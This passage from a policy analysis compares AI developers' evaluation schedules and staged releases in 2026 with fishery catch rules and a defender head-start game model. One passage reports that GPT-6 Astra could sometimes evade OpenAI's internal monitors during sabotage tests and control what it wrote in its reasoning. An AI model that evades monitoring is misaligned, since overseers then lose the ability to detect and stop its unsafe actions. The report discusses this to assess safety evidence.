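| Anthropic, July 2026 | Report every 3 to 6 months | None | Significantly more capable public model or riskier internal one | Company policy |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Monthly internal report | More than 2 times | Major algorithmic breakthrough | Company policy |
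| OpenAI, April 2025 | None for models | None | New frontier model or significant change in deployment | Company policy |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Decide every 6 months whether to update the report | None | Justification materially undermined | Company policy written to meet legal rules |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | None | None | New model or materially better version | Company policy |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Preliminary assessment every 6 months | None | Stages of training, and before deployment | Company policy |
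| Naver, 2025 | Test every 3 months | 6 times | None | Company policy |
| EU Code of Practice | Updated report every 6 months for the most capable models | Developer may choose a trigger | Justification materially undermined | Commits signatories; a way to comply with the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | Summary on internal use every 3 months or on another reasonable schedule | None | New or substantially modified model | Law |

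### What happens when the evidence lapses

The rules do not require a developer to restrict a model when a test or report is overdue. Anthropic's 2026 policy states no consequence for a late Risk Report. An outside reviewer checks roughly once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures, which should reveal any missed deadline. The EU Code and SB 53 oblige developers to report, but their provisions on timing do not limit a model's deployment when a report is late.

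Several rules restrict deployment after a bad result. Anthropic's 2025 policy came closest to restricting a model for lack of evidence. If comprehensive testing could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the company had to treat the model as past the threshold and add stronger safeguards. If it could not add them immediately, it could temporarily block some answers or use a weaker model for the dangerous subject. As a last resort, it would replace the model with one below the threshold. But these measures depended on a decision at the end of an assessment. If six months passed without a completed assessment, the policy did not require Anthropic to treat the model as if it had failed.

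Version 3 removes that precautionary step. The chief executive and the responsible officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, though it did not lower its existing safeguards. The company still says it may pause whenever it considers this appropriate, and has made some separate commitments that depend on what competitors do.

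Under the EU Code's broader condition, signatories may proceed with a model's development, sale or use only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. If they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable, they must take measures before proceeding. A regulator could argue that a badly outdated assessment no longer supports such a determination. But the regulator would have to argue this for the particular model, and the Code sets no age at which an assessment stops counting.

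When restrictions depend on a bad result, a developer that puts off a test also puts off the restriction. Evidence can also be missing altogether. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, a document much like a system card, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. But a rule that required developers to withdraw models whenever tests were late would have drawbacks too. Anthropic's tests were three days late in 2024, and the company says the delay made them better. Under such a rule, its customers would have lost access to its models.

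### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, taken from a proposal that adapts risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. Each score runs from 0 to 100 percent, and firm commitments earn more than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

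Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent, and Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. Scores for how rigorously companies evaluate their models' capabilities ranged from 64 percent for Anthropic to zero for Cohere.

The frameworks did especially badly on monitoring changes outside the model, such as more skilled attackers and cheaper elicitation. Ten of the twelve scored 10 percent or less. Google DeepMind scored 50 percent because it considers information from sources other than model testing, and Meta scored 25 percent for recognising that cost may become less of an obstacle to misuse. Nine companies scored 10 percent or less on watching for new kinds of risk after deployment. Eight scored 25 percent or less on clear commitments to halt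 development when safeguards prove insufficient, and none scored above 50 percent.

These scores rate written promises, so a company with careful but undocumented practices would do badly, and one that breaks detailed promises could do well. The standard is also deliberately demanding for a young field. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third, but published its reasons for every score so that others could check them. The assessment used Anthropic's 2025 policy, so it does not cover Risk Reports.

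The low scores on outside changes fit the wording of the triggers, most of which concern a new model or an improvement to an existing one. Developers could add specific outside changes to their triggers with little effort. For example, they could promise to rerun a hacking test whenever the price of tokens halves or somebody publishes a harness that clearly outperforms the one they used.

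## Could permitted deployment shrink automatically as evaluations age?

Fishery managers on the US Pacific coast use a rule that lowers the permitted catch from most fish stocks (populations managed as a unit) each year until scientists assess the stock again. None of the AI policies and laws in the previous section contains such a rule. Like AI developers, fishery managers have to decide how much to allow when their evidence is uncertain and often old.

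Scientists estimate the size of a fish stock with a statistical model that combines catch records, research surveys and the ages and lengths of sampled fish. Many stocks lack the data for this. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises on more than 250 stocks of fish and shellfish, and more than 60 percent of them have no full assessment.

### Reference points and harvest control rules

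Managers compare each estimate with reference points, which are levels of stock size or fishing pressure that they set in advance. A limit reference point marks the size below which a stock is likely to produce too few young fish. A target reference point marks the size managers want, typically around the one that gives the largest long-term catch. These resemble the limit and target thresholds for AI, except that a fish stock should stay above its limit and a dangerous capability below it.

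Because stock estimates contain errors, ICES's *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) sets a precautionary level above the limit. For one stock of Greenland halibut, ICES (2025) put the limit at 18,213 tonnes of spawning fish. It multiplied this by e^(1.645σ), where σ measures the uncertainty of the estimate on a logarithmic scale. With a σ of 0.19, the precautionary level is 24,895 tonnes. The invented AI example also uses 1.645, because both calculations allow a 5 percent chance of error in one direction.

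A harvest control rule is a formula, fixed in advance, that turns the latest estimate of a fish stock into a permitted amount of fishing. For long-lived stocks with good data, ICES advises full fishing pressure when the spawning stock is at or above a trigger level. Below the trigger, it reduces the pressure in proportion to the size of the stock. If that would still leave the stock below its limit, ICES advises a lower pressure that would bring it back above the limit by the end of the forecast year. If no amount of fishing would allow that, it advises none.

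For the halibut, the trigger is the same as the precautionary level, and full fishing pressure is 0.22, which removes roughly a fifth of the fish in a year. If scientists estimated the spawning stock at 22,000 tonnes, the rule would lower the pressure to 0.19. Managers and fishing fleets can argue about the formula before they know whose catch it will cut, which makes it harder to dismiss an unfavorable estimate later.

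The ICES rule depends mainly on the estimated size of the stock. *Implementing the precautionary approach into fisheries management* contrasts threshold rules like this one with probability-based rules, which reduce the catch limit as scientific uncertainty grows. The Pacific coast method is probability-based.

### How the Pacific coast method works

The Pacific Fishery Management Council recommends catch limits for groundfish. Its *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026) starts from the overfishing limit, the estimated catch above which fishing legally counts as overfishing. The council's scientific committee then sets a lower figure, the acceptable biological catch, to allow for uncertainty in the estimate. The final annual limit may be lower still, for economic or ecological reasons.

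The scientists treat their estimate as the middle of a range of possible values. They assume that the logarithm of the true overfishing limit follows a normal distribution around the logarithm of the estimate, with standard deviation σ. The council chooses how large a chance it will accept that the permitted catch exceeds the true limit. If *z* is the point on the standard normal curve with that chance below it, then:

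acceptable catch = estimated overfishing limit × exp(*z*σ)

The council accepts a chance of at most 45 percent, for which *z* is −0.126. At 50 percent, *z* would be zero and the catch would equal the estimate, with no allowance for uncertainty.

The value of σ depends on the quality of the data and the age of the assessment. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Scientific and Statistical Committee Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019) sets starting values of 0.5, 1 and 2 for three categories of data. For the two better categories, σ rises each year by 7.5 percent of its starting value. For the worst category, σ stays constant because the estimated overfishing limit for those stocks is constant.

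| Quality of data | σ in year 1 | σ in year 10 | Catch factor in year 1 | Catch factor in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Moderate | 1.0 | 1.68 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Poor | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Poor data therefore reduce the permitted catch much more than an old assessment does. The permitted catch is 78 percent of the estimate when the assessment is new but the data are poor, and 90 percent when the assessment is ten years old but the data are good.

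These reductions are small because the council accepts a 45 percent chance of error. With the 5 percent chance used in the AI example, *z* would be −1.645, and an assessment with good data would permit 44 percent of the estimate in its first year and 25 percent in its tenth. A 45 percent chance is easier to defend for fish than for dangerous capabilities, since a somewhat excessive catch in one year may do a stock no lasting harm. An AI developer that copied the formula would have to choose what chance of error to accept, and the reduction for age would depend heavily on that choice.

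The scientific committee sets σ, and the council chooses the accepted chance. US law gives the committee sole authority over the acceptable catch, so the council can ask for more caution than the scientists recommend but not less. The committee also assigns minimum values of σ by category instead of relying on each model's estimate of its error. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Terms of Reference for the Groundfish Stock Assessment Review Process for 2027-2028* (2026), a September draft, explains that models with less data tend to understate their uncertainty because scientists have to assume values for more of their inputs. The draft also divides the two better categories into finer steps, so σ would range from 0.25 for the best assessments to 2.0 for the worst.

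### Where the yearly increase came from

Before 2019, the council used a σ of 0.36 for stocks with good data, however old the assessment was. Scientists sometimes moved an old assessment into a worse category, but they had no formula for deciding when.

Wetzel and Hamel (2019), in *Accounting for increased uncertainty in setting precautionary harvest limits from past assessments*, measured how errors in fish stock assessments grow over time. They took 21 assessment models and built a pessimistic version of each, in which the stock started about a third smaller. They projected both versions ten years ahead, applying to both the catches that managers would have allowed if the original model were right. Each year's catch was too high for the smaller stock, and the two projections usually moved further apart.

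The median gap, measured as a value of σ, grew by 67 percent in ten years, and the council's increase of 7.5 percent a year adds up to almost exactly that. But the growth ranged from hardly any for yelloweye rockfish to a factor of 3.4 for Dover sole, and no single biological trait that Wetzel and Hamel tested predicted it across all the species. Because the council's rule applies the average to every stock with good or moderate data, it is too strict for some stocks and too lenient for others.

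### How such rules have performed

Catch limits for 2025 and draft limits for 2027 give a rough check on the size of the penalty. In 2025 the Pacific Fishery Management Council permitted a catch of 11,237 tonnes of widow rockfish, after a reduction of 8.3 percent that matches the penalty for a good assessment in its sixth year. The draft overfishing limit for 2027 is only 4,916 tonnes, less than half the catch permitted in 2025. Part of the difference may reflect a real decline in the stock between those years. But if the stock was already that small in 2025, a reduction of 8.3 percent was far too little.

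Age does not predict these revisions well. The 2025 reduction for sablefish was 6.5 percent, the amount for an assessment in its second year, but the overfishing limit for 2027 is 62 percent below 2025's. An excessive limit does not always lead to overfishing, because boats often catch much less than they are allowed to. Since 2017, the fleet has taken less than a quarter of the permitted catch for about 40 percent of stocks, according to the National Marine Fisheries Service and Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Flexibilities and Adaptive Management in the Groundfish Fishery* (2025). AI developers are less likely to leave most of their permitted deployment unused.

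The penalty for age is small but has been unpopular. Limits on several important stocks fell after the council first applied it in 2021, and people in the industry said the fishery was in crisis. The limit for canary rockfish was 58 percent lower in 2025 than in 2020, but the rule accounts for little of that drop, because the reduction for uncertainty rose only from 4.4 to 6.5 percent. In 2025 officials nevertheless considered raising the accepted chance of overfishing from 45 to 49.9 percent, which would have almost eliminated the reduction. Their staff had found no other US regional council with a formal rule of this kind.

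Managers also made an exception for black rockfish, which charter boats and small commercial fisheries in Oregon rely on. These fisheries had already lost fishing days to early closures. The council kept the 2020 catch level for 2021 to 2024 while it waited for a new assessment, and planned to return to the normal rule in 2025. AI developers would probably come under similar pressure to exempt their most popular models.

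ICES uses a simpler reduction for many fish stocks with limited data. In 2022 its method first adjusted the previous catch advice to follow the trend in surveys, by no more than 20 percent up or down. It then cut the result by 20 percent as a precaution, unless there was good evidence that the stock was doing well. Together, these steps can lower the advised catch by at most 36 percent. The advice expires after a fixed period, such as two years, but does not shrink each year before then.

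ICES (2016) acknowledged choosing the 20 percent arbitrarily. Its scientists later tested the figure on simulated stocks, whose true size they knew, and found that 25 percent would be safer. They also tested two ways of measuring the trend. One compares the average of the last two years with that of the previous three, and the other compares the last three years with the previous five. The longer comparison was more likely to let a stock fall to a dangerously low level, because it depended more on old data.

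### The invented example with a clock

Some proposals for AI, such as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's automatic retests for models that keep learning, come close to such a rule, but they would trigger a new test without automatically reducing deployment in the meantime. The illustrative rule below combines the sloping shape of the ICES rule with the growing uncertainty of the Pacific coast rule. All its numbers are invented.

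The company again starts from an estimate of 80, with a standard error (SE) of 5 for good data or 10 for sparse data, a target of 90 and a limit of 100. As before, better outside tools raise the model's effective capability by one point a month, but this is now only an average. The company is unsure how fast it happens, so each month adds 4 to the variance, the square of the standard error. After *t* months, the upper bound is:

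upper bound = 80 + *t* + 1.645 × √(SE² + 4*t*)

The company could then allow full deployment while the upper bound is at or below the target of 90, and none once it reaches the limit of 100. In between, the permitted share of full deployment would be (100 − upper bound)/10.

| Months since the test (invented example) | Upper bound, good data | Permitted share | Upper bound, sparse data | Permitted share |
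|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 100% | 96.5 | 36% |
| 1 | 89.9 | 100% | 97.8 | 22% |
| 2 | 91.4 | 86% | 99.1 | 9% |
| 3 | 93.0 | 70% | 100.4 | 0% |
| 4 | 94.5 | 55% | 101.7 | 0% |
| 6 | 97.5 | 25% | 104.3 | 0% |
| 8 | 100.4 | 0% | 106.9 | 0% |

The upper bound reaches the limit after about 7.7 months with good data and about 2.7 months with sparse data. Both times are shorter than when the example counted only the steady drift.

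Nobody has measured the two numbers this result depends on, the one point a month and the 4 added to the variance. A developer could estimate them by retesting old models with current tools, but judging by the fish stocks, an average may fit individual cases badly. The rule also reacts too slowly to sudden changes. If a new tool added six points in the third month, the upper bound with good data would really be 99, which justifies a share of 10 percent, but the schedule would still permit 70 percent.

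Fisheries scientists have considered a more flexible penalty. The CCIEA Team (2024), which advises the Pacific council on ecosystem conditions, listed the option of using tables of ecological risks to inform the yearly increase in uncertainty. An AI developer could similarly raise the monthly figures when somebody publishes a much better attack tool. The developer could also simulate the rule before adopting it, as ICES does, and include sudden jumps in capability and tests that consistently underestimate that capability.

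### Where AI differs from fish

When managers cut the catch, more fish survive to breed, and if the stock recovers, the rule lets fishing increase again. The draft 2027 limit for yelloweye rockfish, which managers had been rebuilding after overfishing, is 113 tonnes, up from 56 in 2025. Cutting an AI model's deployment exposes fewer people to it but does not change its capability.

In the invented example, a new test therefore restores only part of the deployment. Suppose the company retests after six months, again with good data, and measures the expected 86. The upper bound falls from 97.5 to 94.2, and the permitted share rises from 25 to 58 percent. After almost 12 months, the company could not deploy the model at all, even with good data from a new test, because the estimate would be too close to the limit. From then on, it could keep the model available only by improving its safeguards,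 which would raise the limit, or by showing that the model had become less dangerous, for instance because defenders had fixed the flaws it could exploit.

Attackers, unlike fish, could also anticipate a published schedule of cuts and open accounts early, or do their most demanding work before a cut. Others would move to a rival's model, so a cut by one developer would prevent less harm than calculated. The formula treats uncertainty about drift as random error that could go either way, but attackers deliberately look for tools and methods that make a model more dangerous.

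The rule cannot work for published weights because the developer can't recall them. The developer would instead have to apply the whole schedule before publishing. If the company in the example expected people to use the weights for two years, it would want the upper bound to stay below 100 for all 24 months. With good data, that requires a measured capability of no more than about 58, below the 80 at which it could offer the same model in full on its own servers.

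Customers who build products on a hosted model need notice before they lose access to it, and they had none when Anthropic disabled Fable 5. US fisheries guidelines allow managers to phase in a large change in the acceptable catch over up to three years, provided the catch never exceeds the overfishing limit. An AI developer could not wait that long if the risk was growing monthly, but a fixed schedule would still let customers know in advance when they would lose access.

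### What a quarter of full deployment could mean

A fractional cut is harder to define for AI deployment than for a fishing catch. Cutting a catch to a quarter of its usual tonnage means roughly a quarter as many fish die, but cutting deployment to a quarter could mean limiting the number of users, how much the model may do on its own or the functions it offers, and these reduce risk by different amounts.

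Suppose ten of a model's users intend to carry out a serious attack. If the company keeps a random quarter of its users, it removes seven or eight of the ten on average, but there is still a 94 percent chance that at least one remains. Such a cut helps a lot against fraud, where harm adds up over many small cases, but hardly helps if one attacker could cause a catastrophe. In that case, the company would have to vet users to decide which ones to keep.

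The company could instead cut the number of tokens the model may use on each task. In the AI Security Institute's example, a model that succeeds 30 percent of the time with 50 million tokens would succeed about 20 percent of the time with a quarter as many. A lower limit reduces the dangerous ability itself, although an attacker could save the model's progress and continue from another account.

Functions are harder to count, because a quarter of them might include the most dangerous one. A developer could decide in advance which restrictions each share requires. The company in the invented example might adopt these steps:

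| Permitted share (invented example) | Restriction | Starts, with good data |
|---|---|---|
| Below 75% | Only vetted customers may run long tasks without supervision | after 2.7 months |
| Below 50% | Only vetted customers may use the model for security work | after 4.3 months |
| Below 25% | Only vetted customers may use the model at all | after 6 months |
| 0% | No outside access | after 7.7 months |

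With sparse data, the company would start with the first two restrictions already in place. The percentages would only determine when each restriction begins, rather than measure deployment directly. This makes the formula less precise than it looks, but the company could carry it out.

### Frequent but shallow tests

If any new test reset the age of the evidence to zero, a developer could run a shallow test every month and never restrict anything. Whether this would work in the invented example depends on how the company uses the new result. Six months after a good test, the permitted share is 25 percent. Suppose the company then runs a shallow test with a standard error of 10 and measures 86. If this result replaces the old one, the upper bound rises to 102.5 and the company has to end all outside access, whereas without the new test it could have kept the 25 percent share.

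The company could gain unfairly if the rule let it choose the more favourable result. One shallow test would then have a 31 percent chance of increasing the permitted share by luck alone, and running three would raise that chance to 67 percent. Combining all the results, weighted by their precision, removes this advantage. A single shallow test result of 86 would then lower the upper bound to 95.4 and raise the permitted share to 46 percent, which is fair given the extra evidence.

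Statistics cannot correct a test that repeats an outdated set-up. If the company reran its original test with the same tools, it would probably measure 80 again, even though outsiders' better tools had raised the effective capability to 86. With good data, this new result would give an upper bound of 88.2 and restore full deployment, despite containing no information about what had changed.

The Pacific council has partly solved a similar problem. Its scientists can restart the clock with either a full assessment, which re-examines every assumption, or an update, which adds recent data to the old model. A catch-only projection corrects only the record of how many fish the fleet caught, and it doesn't restart the clock. An AI developer could likewise refuse to restart the clock for a test that left out current tools and attack methods.

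Updates still compete with full assessments for the same scientists. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Groundfish Management Team Report on New Methodology Informing Sigma Values* (2019), which calls the yearly increase a "staleness penalty", warned that frequent updates of the most valuable stocks could leave less capacity for full assessments, although many stocks had never had one. The Council's 2026 draft advises against updating an assessment that is ten or more years old, because methods and the fishery may have changed too much.

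An AI developer could keep two clocks, one for the time since its last test of any kind and one for the time since its last full evaluation. A quick retest would reduce the sampling error and restart only the first clock. The allowance for better tools and elicitation would keep growing with the second until the developer carried out a full evaluation. Somebody other than the developer would have to decide which tests count as full, much as the council's scientific committee decides how uncertain an assessment is.

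## What does a staged release teach, and what can it not?

A developer can start with little deployment and widen it as evidence comes in, instead of cutting deployment as evidence ages. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued any text people gave it. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It published versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between these steps it worked with university researchers and looked for signs of misuse, and by November it had seen no strong evidence of any.

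Because OpenAI was publishing weights, it could withhold the next version but could not recall the ones it had already released. It also had little control over when comparable models became public. In August, two recent graduates published their own replica of the largest version, three months before OpenAI released the original.

In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and decides after each one whether to continue. The developer sees how people really use the model, which is hard to learn any other way, and a mistake affects only those who already have access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged at a launch in September 2026 that it was still uncertain how a new model behaves once released. If the early users are defenders, such as companies that maintain widely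 used software, they also get time to fix flaws before attackers can use the same model to find them.

### What a stage needs

A stage is an experiment as well as a restriction, so the developer should settle its terms before it begins:

- a question that these particular users can help to answer
- a duration
- the results that would widen access
- the results that would withdraw it

A developer that starts a staged release without a question to answer collects anecdotes. If it has not decided beforehand what would lead it to widen or withdraw access, it will have to decide while customers are waiting and the sales team has a date in mind.

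In the invented example, the company with sparse data could release its model only to vetted customers. It might give them eight weeks to report whether their tools make the model more capable than the company's own harness did. The company would then retest the model with the best of those tools, on enough new tasks to bring the standard error down to 5, which would put the upper bound 8.2 points above the new estimate. If the estimate was below about 81.8, the bound would be within the target of 90 and the company would widen access. If the estimate was above about 91.8, the bound would pass the limit of 100 and the company would withdraw the model. For estimates in between, the company would keep the restriction in place.

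### Four staged releases in 2026

In early April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave roughly 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code for flaws. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company as saying at the time that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It planned to try out new safeguards on a less risky Opus model, and hoped eventually to offer Mythos-class models to everyone.

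Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 2 June that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. The company concluded that the slow part of security work was now checking, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. A capability test would not have shown this. Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and made each meet its security requirements first. A staged release limits harm only while the developer controls who has access, and a thief who took over one partner's account would get the same model as the partner.

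In the same post, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built yet. A week later, on 9 June according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), it released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic may have thought that passing risky questions to a weaker model met its condition. But nobody outside the company could have predicted from the condition that the model would meet it within a week.

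OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June with roughly 20 customers, both because the government had asked it to and because it was uncertain about the model's uses. It wanted to learn whether the safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still do their normal work. The preview was a good test of the effect on legitimate users, since customers can report blocked work within days, but a poor test of whether the safeguards constrained misuse, because OpenAI had picked these customers for being trustworthy.

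OpenAI promised broader access "in the coming weeks" but did not name any result that would speed it up or delay it. According to Notebookcheck, the model became generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. DataNorth's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna* reports that the US Department of Commerce had approved the wider launch.

GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September, by which time OpenAI had classified it as Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access would get it first, and subscribers and developers "in the coming days". OpenAI widened access for advanced security work on a separate schedule. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes starting with a small group of alpha testers, after which other defenders would get access through a programme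 called Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI deliberately started with strict safeguards. It expected them to interrupt users more at launch than it ultimately intended, and planned to adjust them as it learned which interruptions were unnecessary. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company accepted that the limits would also stop some legitimate defensive work.

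Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Its chief AI architect, Koray Kavukçuoğlu, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach". Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that only a vetted group of cybersecurity experts would get the model at first, to keep it from hackers. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* adds that these partners may not resell or share their access, and that Google gave no date for a public release.

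That release came two weeks later. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that free users still had no access. The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* reports that Google also promised to admit hundreds more partners to its programme for defenders, who get a version with specialised security abilities.

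| Model | Start in 2026 | First users | Next step | Announced condition for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early April | About 50 organisations | About 150 more organisations from 2 June | New partners meet security requirements; general release of such models needs much better safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | Roughly 20 customers | General availability on 9 July | More testing and coordination with partners |
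| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Daybreak Access organisations | Paying customers, planned within days | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Vetted security teams | Paying customers and developers in mid-October | Feedback from testers |

None of these conditions is measurable. Anthropic's condition for general release comes closest to a real test, since it requires a safeguard that the developer might fail to build. OpenAI and Google seem to have planned to widen access after a short while unless something went wrong. That can be a sensible rule, but it depends on the conditions for stopping, and neither company announced any.

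### How much a quiet stage rules out

Suppose a developer gives 10,000 people access for a month and finds no serious misuse. By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of serious misuse is 3 cases per 10,000 user-months. At that upper bound, 100 million users would produce 30,000 cases a month.

To lower the bound to one case a month among 100 million users, the developer would need 300 million user-months without a case. Collecting those would take three months of full release, which the stage was supposed to justify beforehand.

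The developer can do better by taking more steps. After a stage with no cases, the number of cases in the next stage could plausibly be as high as three times the ratio of the two stages' sizes. If the developer goes from 10,000 users to 100,000 for a month, that means up to 30 cases. If no cases appear that month, it can expand to a million users, again with up to 30 cases, and four such tenfold steps take it from 10,000 users to 100 million. The developer can stop at any step when the first case appears, whereas jumping straight from 10,000 to 100 million users would risk up to 30,000 cases in the first month. Going from a small group of partners to every paying customer within two weeks is much closer to that jump.

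Small stages are good at finding common problems. If one user in a thousand runs into a fault each month, it will appear an average of ten times in a stage of 10,000 user-months, and the chance of missing it is about 1 in 22,000. But a very small stage can miss even fairly common faults. If each of Sol's 20 or so customers counts as one trial and none had a particular problem, up to 14 percent of similar customers might still have it.

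These bounds assume that the developer notices every case. If it detects only one in ten, a stage of 10,000 user-months with no detected cases is consistent with 300,000 cases a month after full release. Misuse can also surface after the stage ends, because a careful attacker may spend weeks inside a network before doing any damage.

To detect more problems with Astra, OpenAI monitors the model's reasoning and actions whenever outside users let it work with tools, and can stop an action that looks unauthorised. That should catch frequent misbehaviour early. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found this evasion mostly when testers told the model to evade monitoring, and Astra broke safety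 restrictions less often than Sol overall. Still, a lack of alerts is weaker evidence that the model is behaving safely if it can avoid setting them off.

More users and better monitoring do not help a developer test its safeguards against attackers if the early users are vetted customers. If the vetting works perfectly, the developer will see no deliberate misuse whether its safeguards are excellent or useless, so seeing none should not change its opinion of them. A later stage could admit ordinary applicants at random, but very few of them would be attackers, and a skilled attacker can wait for the full release. Developers learn more by paying people to attack the safeguards. OpenAI continued this kind of testing with outside experts during Sol's preview.

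Early partners may also use a different version from everyone else. Google's security partners get abilities that the ordinary version of Argon lacks, and OpenAI's alpha testers could do work that Astra's normal safeguards would block. Their experience shows little about how often the normal safeguards will interrupt legitimate users or fail to stop criminals.

Vetted partners are much more useful for showing what a model can do. They know their own systems, bring their own tools and may have months to work with the model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) gives the example of Mozilla, which used Mythos Preview before its public release to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. A result like this can prove that a model is more capable than the developer's tests suggested, but a partner's failure,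 like a tester's, does not prove that the model lacks a capability.

### How long a head start should defenders get?

Mozilla's case also illustrates the other purpose of a stage, which is to give defenders time. *The Oracle's Gambit*, which appeared in July 2026, models this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the others respond. The players are an AI lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first and commits to a number of weeks during which only the defender has its new model. Choosing zero weeks amounts to a public release. The lab can also choose an embargo, which keeps the model from both sides.

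The defender and the attacker then compete over one to three software flaws for up to 48 weeks, each taking one action a week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install the patch at a steady rate over nine weeks, which matches an industry average of about 63 days to fix a flaw. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The attacker can instead wait for the patch and work backwards from it to the flaw. An attacker with a working exploit can strike every week, but does less damage as more users install the patch.

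Every step towards a patch or an exploit, apart from shipping, has a chance of success that depends on which AI model the player has. With Opus 4.6, the attacker's weekly chance of building an exploit is 14 percent, and with Mythos Preview it is 26 percent. The defender's chance of writing a patch rises less, from 24 to 31 percent. A step with a 25 percent weekly chance takes four weeks on average, so the paper's rates imply these average times for a single flaw:

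| Who has which model | Defender ships a patch | Attacker builds an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

When both sides switch to Mythos Preview, both become faster, but the attacker's lead grows from about one and a half weeks to three. If only the defender switches, the patch comes out about a week and a half before the exploit.

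Landolt and colleagues find that defenders benefit from having a better model than attackers, but gain little when both sides upgrade. They measure losses on a scale where 1 is the damage a fully exposed flaw causes in one week. Moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview reduced the defender's losses only slightly, from 13.79 to 13.22, and raised the paper's measure of attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34. When the attacker had to stay on the older model, losses were 9.47 and attack frequency was 0.26.

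The lab weighs the losses it prevents against the penalty for delay. With two flaws and a penalty of 0.05 a week, its best choice for the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is a head start of 24 weeks. Compared with an immediate public release, this improves the defender's result by 3.48 and gives the lab a total delay penalty of 1.2. If the penalty were more than about 0.145 a week, a 24-week head start would be worse than an immediate public release, although a shorter one might still be worthwhile. Early access is generally more attractive when the new model is a large advance on the old one and the penalty for delay is low. An embargo delays the lab even more and gives the defender no advantage.

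Landolt and colleagues see Project Glasswing as a real example of such a head start, for a model whose gains were mostly in attacking. Later head starts in 2026 were far shorter. In the game, a defender needs at least four weeks to ship a patch, even if every step works the first time, so the two weeks Google's security partners had would not have been enough. Real defenders can sometimes work faster. The comparison is also unfair to OpenAI and Google in one respect, because their public versions came with safeguards, whereas the attacker in the game gets the model's full abilities as soon as the head start ends.

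There is little reason to trust the exact figure of 24 weeks. The best head start is 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 with two, but Anthropic's partners found thousands. There are no public data on how much a lab loses from delay, so Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and picked one that made a head start of intermediate length the best choice.

The success rates are guesses too. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer, who read benchmark results and estimated the weekly chances of success. To test whether early access for the defender was still the best choice under different rates, they drew new rates at random from the spread of these estimates, 150 times for each of four transitions between models. It was the best choice in 80 to 95 percent of the draws, and the share was highest for Mythos Preview.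 But the spread reflects only how far the five characters disagreed, and they may well share the same mistakes because one AI model played all of them.

The paper's most doubtful assumption is that the attacker cannot get an equally good model during the head start. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. A head start of 24 weeks is only slightly shorter than six months, and it would end at once if the model were stolen or leaked. The game also has a single defender who protects everyone, whereas Anthropic's partners could mostly protect only their own software. Landolt and colleagues leave rival labs, unequal defenders and safeguards to future work.

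The basic argument holds despite most of these doubts, because it depends mainly on defenders having more steps to complete than attackers. This difference is a plausible assumption of the model, but it could change. When Landolt and colleagues varied the success rates, those for testing and writing patches affected the outcome most. If AI made those steps much faster, defenders would need less of a head start, so Anthropic's decision to shift its support for partners towards patching makes sense.

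### Government review before release

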